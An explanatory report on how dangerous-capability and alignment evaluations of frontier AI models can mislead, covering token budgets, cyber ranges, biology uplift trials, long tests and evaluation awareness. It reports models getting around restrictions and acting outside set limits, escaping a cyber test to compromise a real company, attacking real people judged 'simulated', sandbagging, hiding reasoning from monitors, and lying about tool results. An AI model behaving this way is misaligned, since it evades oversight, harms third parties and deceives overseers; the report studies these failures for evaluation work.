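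The token budget also affects AISI's time horizons, which measure the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The trend among models released over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A forecast based on the smaller budget would therefore probably give too late a date for when models will reach a dangerous level.

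In a separate study of its cyber ranges, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no particular technical skill from the operator. A criminal who could not build a better scaffold could therefore pay for a longer run instead.

The benefit of more tokens varies by benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues compared budgets typical of published tests with much larger ones on several benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points on average. On HealthBench, going from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak. If so, a small budget threatens the validity of hacking tests more than that of tests of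 written advice. But the gains on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, suggest that the rule has exceptions.

Running out of tokens does not prove that a model needed more of them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model reached its token limit on about 81 percent of the CyBench hacking puzzles it failed. Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made very little difference, and the testers concluded that the model was probably wasting tokens. This is good evidence that the limit did not cause every failure, but a single doubling covers only a small part of the range that AISI studied, so the model might still have solved some of the failed puzzles with 50 million tokens.

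An evaluator can check whether a budget was large enough by plotting the success rate against the tokens spent. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models were still improving on AISI's hacking puzzles at 50 million tokens. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off on The Last Ones by 100 million, so a bigger budget alone would probably have added little. But a flat curve applies only to the scaffold tested, and with a better scaffold the success rate could start rising again.

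### GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but the system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) complained that OpenAI had published no safety tests of Pro, which was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. Pro scored 58.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 53.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mahajan and the co-author had noticed the problem by accident, after they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the previous Pro model instead of the cheaper Thinking version and got surprisingly high scores.

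They did not think Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's safeguards would limit misuse. They worried about the precedent and about losing information on how fast dangerous capabilities were advancing. They conceded that OpenAI might have run tests without publishing them.

The critics later corrected the post to say that Pro was probably the Thinking model with a scaffold that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and selects the best result, rather than a separate model. OpenAI had also been releasing Pro versions without their own cards since at least o3-pro, and others had already complained about it. Mahajan and the co-author still recommended that outsiders test such releases quickly, because the complete system was more capable than the model alone.

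A commenter on the post defended what they took to be OpenAI's policy. They argued that if the Thinking model is safe to deploy, anything that only adds scaffolding to it must be safe too, because the original tests should already have considered malicious scaffolds. This reasoning holds up to a point. Customers can build something close to Pro by asking the Thinking model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer, though they cannot copy Pro exactly because OpenAI does not give them access to the full reasoning. A safety assessment of the Thinking model that ignored such scaffolds would have been inadequate even if OpenAI had never sold Pro.

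The defence assumes that the original tests used a setup at least as strong as Pro, or left a margin large enough to cover the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives little support for the first possibility. OpenAI tried several elicitation methods, but calls the results "a lower bound for potential capabilities" and adds that longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal more capability. The results therefore cannot rule out that the model would reach a threshold with some other scaffold. The defence also requires Pro to use the same weights, which was the commenter's impression, but the card does not establish it.

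How much a separate test of Pro matters depends on the area. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as "High" in biology and cybersecurity and had applied the corresponding safeguards, so a better score from Pro could have changed the rating only by approaching "Critical". In AI self-improvement, OpenAI concluded that the Thinking model had no plausible chance of reaching "High". A test of Pro would have been most useful there, because OpenAI based that conclusion on what the model failed to do. The model may have been far enough below "High" to make the extra test unnecessary, but OpenAI would have to show how far below it was and how much Pro's scaffold typically adds.

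OpenAI had followed a better rule with GPT-5 in 2025. It tested the Pro version separately on biology because parallel computation could raise the scores and the underlying model was already near the "High" threshold. Under this rule, a developer has to retest when the likely gain in scores could change the decision, but doesn't have to repeat every test for every scaffold.

### Safety margins

Developers can allow for weak elicitation by setting the threshold for action below the level they consider dangerous. If a model would be dangerous at a success rate of 50 percent with an attacker's best methods, the developer might add safeguards once the model reaches 25 percent in the developer's own test. Google DeepMind planned in 2024 to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months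 of fine-tuning progress. It intended its early-warning tests to leave a buffer for improvement between rounds. A margin for weak elicitation has to be added to that buffer, because a test can underestimate what the model can already do.

A round margin such as 25 points needs evidence, some of which can come from a budget curve. If evaluators stop at 2.5 million tokens and an attacker could use 50 million, the difference is about 4.3 doublings. At 5.4 points per doubling, as in AISI's illustration, the larger budget accounts for 23 points, leaving about 2 of the 25 points for a better scaffold or further training. The developer could reduce the required margin by running the longer test.

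To set a margin for better scaffolds, a developer can record how much outsiders improved on each of its earlier models' original scores after release. It could base the margin on the largest increase rather than the average, since a single missed capability may be enough to cause harm. The 66-point gain that GPT-4 Turbo made at exploiting software flaws with a better scaffold would have exceeded any margin of ordinary size. A developer can also give a second team more time and see how far it beats the first. If a month of extra work adds 15 points, a margin of 10 is too small. Finding no improvement is some reassurance, although both teams may have overlooked the same method.

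Margins based on older models may be too small for newer ones, which gain more from large computing budgets. Margins also have to reflect the attacker's access. A claim about what a thief could do with the model needs a wider margin than a claim about what a customer could do, because a thief can also fine-tune the model.

A margin is useless if the test gives a score of zero until the model is already dangerous. With a budget of 10 million tokens, every model that AISI tested would have scored zero for completing The Last Ones, however close it came. The average number of steps completed was more informative. At that budget, it rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Developers can get a similar early warning from easier versions of a task, provided that any model that can do the real task can also do the easier one.

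Wide margins lead developers to restrict harmless models. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers considering whether a score close to a threshold calls for deeper evaluation. A low-budget test with a wide margin can clear the models far below the threshold, and developers can then test the rest with larger budgets, better scaffolds and more attempts. This works only if the margin is wide enough that the first test clears no model that might be dangerous.

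## Stand-in tasks, environments and people

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a hospital's network or teach a stranger to grow a dangerous virus, so they set a safer task in an artificial environment, sometimes with volunteers in place of criminals. Any of these substitutions can change the result, even when the model has good tools and a generous budget. Stopping a test after an hour can also change the result if the deployed model will work for days.

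### When failure at a proxy is reassuring

When a model succeeds at a proxy task, evaluators may conclude that it could also cause the real harm. This is valid only if success at the task is sufficient for causing the harm. They may also take failure as evidence that the model could not cause the harm, which is valid only if success at the task is necessary. Few tasks meet both conditions. Knowing basic network commands may be necessary for a long attack on a company, but it is far from sufficient. Completing a realistic 32-step attack is much closer to sufficient, but it isn't necessary if some attackers could do the damage in ten steps.

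Safety claims usually rely on a model failing a proxy task, so Barnett and Thiergart focus on whether a model must be able to do that task to cause the harm. If it could cause the harm any other way, failing the task does not show that it is incapable of the harm, however carefully the evaluators ran the test.

An AI agent that fails every test of finding unknown software flaws might still be able to break into companies. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Evaluators who test only for flaw-finding might therefore wrongly report that an agent cannot break in.

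Most dangerous systems may also need the ability that a proxy tests, while others can cause the harm without it. Suppose that evaluators put the chance that a system is dangerous at 20 percent before testing, and that harmless systems always fail the proxy. If 90 percent of dangerous systems would pass, a failure lowers the chance to about 2 percent (0.02 / 0.82). If only half would pass, a failure lowers it only to about 11 percent (0.10 / 0.90). Making the proxy harder would not help, because more of the dangerous systems would fail it, so a test meant to rule out danger should be easier than causing the harm.

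Barnett and Thiergart find the assumption easier to defend for human misuse than for an AI system acting on its own, because evaluators can ask experts how criminals work. Even then, a hostile state may know methods that the experts don't. The assumption is strongest when a step is physically necessary. For example, anyone who wants to produce a virus has to handle biological material, whether a person or an AI wrote the plan.

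Developers make a similar assumption about future models when they test for precursors, skills that they expect a model to acquire before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart think that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor, but they say that nobody can yet justify such an ordering rigorously. Even when the ordering is correct, the precursor gives no warning if a model acquires both skills between one round of tests and the next.

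Another approach is to measure how well a proxy predicts performance on other tasks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose describing tasks along several dimensions, calculating how similar they are, and checking that performance on the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks that are safe to run. Their example of a minimum standard is that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in new data. This would expose a useless proxy, but a proxy could pass and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers would also have to extrapolate from the safe tasks to the dangerous one, because they can't ethically test the prediction there.

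### Puzzles, ranges and real networks

Before it built its own cyber ranges, AISI adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described these puzzles as unrealistic, not complex enough, and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders do. Some of these limits make an attack look easier than it is, since every puzzle has a solution and nobody locks the attacker out after a noisy first attempt. But puzzles can also make attacks look harder, because they fix the target, whereas a criminal can try thousands of companies and attack the weakest. A model that fails most puzzles may therefore still be useful to a criminal with no particular target.

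AISI's early ranges, such as The Last Ones, contained a planted attack route, and the attacker started with a foothold inside the network. A planted route makes scoring easy, because evaluators can count the steps completed, but it also guarantees that the network can be compromised. In April 2026, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. By May, according to AISI, a second company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

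AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed it, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

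Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network divided into corporate, management and research sections. The network's protections include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The models started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. They had to gain administrative control of the research section and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave them no further guidance.

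In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78 percent. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is less certain, because leaving out unfinished runs inflates the rate if the model was stuck when they ended.

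AISI listed many ways the range differs from a real network. The table gives the likely direction of each bias in using the results to estimate how often the same model would break into a real, well-defended company.

| Feature of the test | Likely bias in the success rate |
|---|---|
| No security staff, and no human or AI response to an attack | Too high |
| A Windows feature that isolates stored login details was off | Too high |
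| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Too high for companies that update promptly |
| A router error let the models skip the outermost machines | Too high |
| The models' safeguards were off | Too high for ordinary customers, but not for someone who has defeated the safeguards |
| No real users | Too low, because there was nobody to deceive |
| No old or forgotten systems | Too low |
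| No human helper, and room for a better scaffold or bigger budget | Too low |
| Small network with no cloud services | Unclear |
| A single narrow goal | Too high for harms that need further steps, too low for harms that need less access |

The two Astra models succeeded every time, so the biases that matter for them are the ones that made the test too easy. A better scaffold or a careless employee could only have made their attacks faster or cheaper. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the biases that made the test too hard matter more. Its failures don't show that it would fail against a company with old servers and real employees, or that it couldn't steal a valuable file without first gaining control of the whole research section. They are even weaker evidence of how it would perform against weakly defended networks.

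The most serious omission is probably security staff. In a typical run, GPT-6.2 Astra worked for more than 15 hours, which would give a security team plenty of time to intervene if the attack set off alarms that they took seriously. Without hiring a team, AISI could record every suspicious event and check how early a competent defender would have had enough evidence to act. Simulated staff would be better, because they could cut off the attacker's access and force it to adapt. In April, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

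Some of the omissions were side effects of building an artificial network. According to Zorz, AISI turned off the Windows protection because it worked badly when one virtual machine ran inside another. The router error was accidental. Real companies make configuration errors too, so the error doesn't make the range unrealistic, but it weakens any claim that the models broke through the outer defences.

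Zero Energy also weakens Barnett and Thiergart's distinction between misuse and autonomous AI. The models designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A criminal who gives such an agent a target and waits is misusing AI, but the agent chooses how to reach the target. Evaluators who study only how human criminals work could then overlook the agent's method.

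The result was still good enough for some decisions. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress had changed the risk calculation for all organisations. Most networks are less secure than Zero Energy, so a company does not need to know how the models would fare against an excellent security team before improving its defences. But a developer arguing that good defenders would stop the attacks would need evidence that the range does not provide.

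Tests on real products avoid some of these problems. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, runs a set of challenges called FrontierCyber in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
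| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra failed every Elite challenge, although it had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. These results are compatible, because finding new flaws in a product is a different task from taking over a network, but they are a reason not to assume that AISI's hardest range is the hardest target an attacker could face. Both models also did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. The difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, a model that fails tasks humans consider easier may still succeed at harder ones.

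A copy of a working system can include the clutter that Zero Energy lacks. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging version of its own research platform, a copy used for trying out changes. The teams found and fixed several real problems. The environment was realistic, but AISI's own specialists directed the work, so the exercise is better evidence about how models can help defenders than about an outsider's chances of getting in.

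The evidence from real networks comes mostly from accidents. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models had got out of a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident proves that a model can break into a real company's systems, but it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because nobody planned the attempt or counted comparable failures. Martin reported that, as of September, observers had not seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches. That is weak evidence of safety, since criminals may have limited access to the best models, or victims may not have noticed some attacks.

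### From biology questions to laboratory work

In biology, the usual threat is a person who uses a model for advice. A set of questions put to the model measures the quality of the advice, but the person also has to ask for the right thing, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the work by hand. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing people with ordinary resources such as web search, people with an AI system, and the AI system alone. They define uplift as a ratio,

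U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

so U = 1 means that the AI system made no difference. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the system has given people a new capability.

The ratio U can be misleading. If 40 percent of people succeed without AI, U cannot exceed 2.5, however good the system is. U can also be infinite by chance when the sample is small. If the true success rate without AI is 2 percent, a group of 30 people will have no successes more than half the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55), and one success in the AI group would then make U infinite.

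Trials done entirely on computers have found large effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks. Those with the models were about 4.2 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a model's own score can overestimate what an unskilled person will get from it. The study was also small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks, typically one each. The ten people gave hundreds of answers, but so few participants provide limited evidence about novices in general.

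CSIS cites another study, in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20 percent of people succeeded with the internet alone, about 54 percent would succeed with the model. That would still be a large increase, but only in how many people could write a plan.

The best evidence about carrying out such work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had mostly involved ten people or fewer. From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory on five tasks that together represent building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned participants to use either the internet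 alone or the internet and the frontier language models of the time. Independent assessors judged the results.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core workflow (5.2 percent), as did 5 of the 76 people in the internet group, who had no models (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. That gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

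How reassuring this is depends on how large an effect would be dangerous. For the complete workflow, U is about 0.8, but with only nine successes in total, a rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect. The trial was easily large enough to detect an increase of that size, and its result excludes one. But it would have missed a doubling about 70 percent of the time, and a doubling could matter a great deal if a thousand people were trying to make a virus.

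The trial was also a proxy in several respects. The participants had a working laboratory and a defined set of tasks, whereas a criminal would have to obtain equipment and decide what to do with it. These advantages probably raised success rates in both groups and may have hidden how much a model could help with planning. On the other hand, a determined criminal might keep trying for years longer than the volunteers did. The trial also measured how the average novice performed, but the greatest risk may come from the person most skilled at getting help from a model.

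The models tested were more than six months old when the result was published in February 2026, and they are now several generations behind. They were probably less helpful than newer models, so the finding that they had little effect is weak evidence about the newer ones. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgement did not come from a comparable trial, but it is a good reason not to rely on the 2025 result for current models.

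The more durable finding is that high scores on biology questions did not translate into an equally large effect in the laboratory. Handling cells requires tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Better models may close some of this gap, for example by diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph, and users may get better at asking for help. Another trial would be needed to measure how much the gap narrows.

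Vaccaro and colleagues propose using forecasts between trials. Researchers would use past studies to estimate how uplift rises with scores on public benchmarks, then apply the formula to a new model's scores and run a new trial only when the forecast came close to a threshold. This would save a lot of money, but there are few large trials to fit the formula to. Forecasts for the newest models would also extrapolate beyond the data, and benchmark scores have already proved a poor guide to laboratory success. For now, researchers could update the evidence more cheaply by repeating one sensitive part of the trial, such as growing cells, with each new generation of models.

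Human trials face the same delay in cybersecurity. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that the research organisation ran for AISI from September 2025 to January 2026. In it, 157 participants in several skill tiers attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. The trial ended about three months before AISI published the first complete AI attack on The Last Ones. An agent can now take over a network by itself, so testing the AI system alone already shows much of what a novice could achieve by starting it and leaving it to work. Trials with people remain more important in biology, because a novice who wants to grow a virus cannot yet hand over the laboratory work to an AI system.

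### Tests that end too soon

The length of a test can matter as much as its setting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. After testing the model, OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access, but paused that access when the model behaved in ways the tests had not revealed.

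The failures had a common pattern. When the model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way to finish the task, and it sometimes acted outside the limits set for it. Earlier models had usually stopped and reported back. In one case the model took about an hour to get past a restriction, so a 30-minute test of the same situation would have shown it staying within its limits.

Longer tasks reveal more failures partly because they give a model more time to fail. If a model has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in each hour of work, a one-hour test will miss the problem 99 percent of the time, but a 100-hour task has about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If this were the only reason, evaluators could expect to learn about as much from 100 one-hour tests.

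OpenAI's account suggests that even many short tests would not be enough. OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, so a model may be riskier in its fiftieth hour of work than in its first. Some harmful plans also consisted of steps that each looked acceptable on its own. To detect such failures, evaluators have to let the model work for as long as it will in deployment and then examine the whole record. If the tasks take days, this can delay a release, which gives developers a reason to rely on shorter tests.

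OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. To check the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards.

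This evidence is encouraging but limited. The recreated situations were imperfect copies, and the model may not have attempted the same thing again. The recreations also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about, which the new safeguards were designed to catch. A few weeks of restricted use by staff is a better test for unknown failures, because staff use the real system for real work.

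OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should combine testing with a small, closely monitored release that they can reverse. This worked reasonably well for the failures OpenAI describes, because it noticed them and could switch the model off. The approach is much riskier for dangerous capabilities, because the first failure in use could be an attack on someone else's network, and pausing access would not undo the damage.

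## Models that recognise a test, and tests built from real use

An artificial task can also mislead evaluators when the model recognises it as artificial. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". A model that recognises a test may or may not write that it is in one, and it may or may not act differently. The result is still sound if the model behaves exactly as it would with a customer. But if it behaves better than usual and writes nothing about the test, the record will look just as reassuring and will be wrong.

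Evaluators therefore need a model to behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. An invariant model could recognise every test without spoiling the results. Anthropic asks for this invariance in the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and lets Claude say when it suspects a test.

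### Measuring recognition, and why silence proves little

Researchers measure recognition by showing a model the record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, and the record's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best.

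The wording of the questions affects the results. A fixed set of questions underestimated some models by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately. Even then, the method measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, so it does not show that the model recognises tests unprompted during a task.

Researchers usually have a second model read a model's output, including any written reasoning, to check whether it mentions being in a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* for six open-weight models, using prompts from an honesty test. For every model, at least 93.9 percent of outputs contained no sign of awareness.

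They also examined the long lists of numbers that the models use internally to represent text. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the paired prompts' numbers to get a direction along which they could score any other prompt. In the best layer of each model, these scores separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But the prompts that looked most like tests by this measure were hardly more likely to make the model mention a test, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19.

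The result shows that a model can register a difference without mentioning it. It does not prove that the model uses this internal signal, and part of the signal may reflect the style of test questions. In one case that Heidari and colleagues cite, an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a new model was misaligned because the model mentioned too often that it was being tested. A model that recognised just as many tests without mentioning them would not have raised that concern.

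Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested more directly whether models can behave differently in tests without mentioning them. They trained coding models to use type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The main model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model 65 points more often. This shows that the behaviour can persist after the mentions are removed. Because the researchers trained the models to have this habit, the experiment doesn't measure how often models develop one on their own.

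It is also becoming easier for models to recognise a test without saying so in their written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misconduct are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. One of these properties is models' need to write their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recognising a test probably takes much less reasoning than solving such problems. The news report adds that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

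### Experiments that change what a model believes

The direct way to find out whether awareness of a test affects behaviour is to change only what the model believes about being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports such an experiment on a bias in which a model's own values influence its answers. The researchers ran a task called Donation Bet with its normal prompt, and again with an opening note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. For almost all the models, the note increased mentions of testing in the reasoning, and it greatly reduced the bias.

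Measuring the bias only with the note in place would have badly underestimated it. However, the note may have worked partly as a hint, since telling a model that its behaviour is being examined also encourages it to be careful. The experiment shows that announcing a test can distort the result, but a model that only suspects a test might change its behaviour less. Without the note, most models gave little or no clear sign of suspecting a test. For closed models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit signs of suspicion.

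Researchers with access to a model's internals can change whether it treats a situation as a test without adding any text. They do this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction like the one Heidari and colleagues found. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. When Anthropic suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This result would be expected if the model had been behaving well partly because it detected signs of a test. But suppressing those features may also have made the model worse at detecting harmful requests, which would increase misbehaviour for a different reason.

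*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that steering towards or away from test awareness significantly changed the safety behaviour of several open reasoning models, and that the effect varied between models. Evaluators therefore can't measure the effect in one model and correct other models' scores by the same amount.

The effect also depends on which kind of test the model treats a prompt as. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than as a test of its limits. Some of this gap may come from the prompts, because a more harmful request looks more like a test of limits. Even so, suppressing both beliefs together could have effects that partly cancel out.

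A model can behave worse when it believes that nothing in its setting is real. During one of AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. The incident supports this advice because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can do real harm.

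The newest models now routinely suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of AISI's tests of a pre-release Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was, or how often it acted differently as a result. According to cheema, Anthropic looked more closely at whether this awareness affected the same model's behaviour. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal state to review the records of an automated audit, and a judge then scored the records. The judge connected the awareness to a specific choice the model had made in 43 percent of the records, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

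cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The objection is fair. If awareness affected 43 percent of the records but changed only the tone of a reply, the audit would still be sound, whereas a much smaller share would matter if the model had refrained from sabotage. A paired experiment like the one in *Value Leakage* could estimate the difference.

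### Why ability scores are less exposed

A test of behaviour measures what a model chooses to do, which may change if the model thinks evaluators are watching. Tests of ability, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, measure what the model can do when it tries. These puzzles are obviously tests, but if a model recognises one and does its best, its score is still accurate.

A model may score below its ability if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining, or if it refuses a hacking task because it mistakes it for a test of its willingness to cause harm. Evaluators can largely deal with refusals by testing a helpful-only model. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to deal with because it looks like a lack of skill.

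*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that models can sandbag (deliberately underperform) when they recognise a test. The researchers optimised prompts until models gave wrong answers to questions that they otherwise answered correctly. In 2,402 of 2,419 such cases, the model had reasoned openly about the evaluation, and it gave the right answer again when the researchers replaced that reasoning with its reasoning from a normal run. The open reasoning about the evaluation is stronger evidence than the effect of the replacement, because the normal reasoning had already led to the right answer. But the researchers had searched for prompts that produce this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that models sandbag without such prompts.

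For now, evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for claims that a model will not misuse its abilities than for claims that it lacks them. It becomes just as big a problem for claims of inability if the model has both a motive to fail and enough skill to fail convincingly. Awareness can also raise ability scores when a model uses its knowledge of the test to cheat.

### Replaying real conversations

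Building a test from real use is one way to keep it from looking like a test. In deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described in July 2026, a new model answers messages that people sent to an earlier one. The researchers wanted to know how often a model would misbehave after release. Conventional tests are poorly suited to that question because evaluators deliberately choose difficult prompts.

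For example, before GPT-5.4 was released, people were using GPT-5.2. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. Another model then grades each reply against a fixed list of faults, and the share of replies showing each fault is the forecast of its rate after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the rates.

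The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some cover forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and others cover dishonest or otherwise misaligned conduct, such as inventing tool results.

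The GPT-5.4 forecasts ranged from nearly exact to badly wrong. The table shows three of the better ones and three of the worse ones, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
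| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
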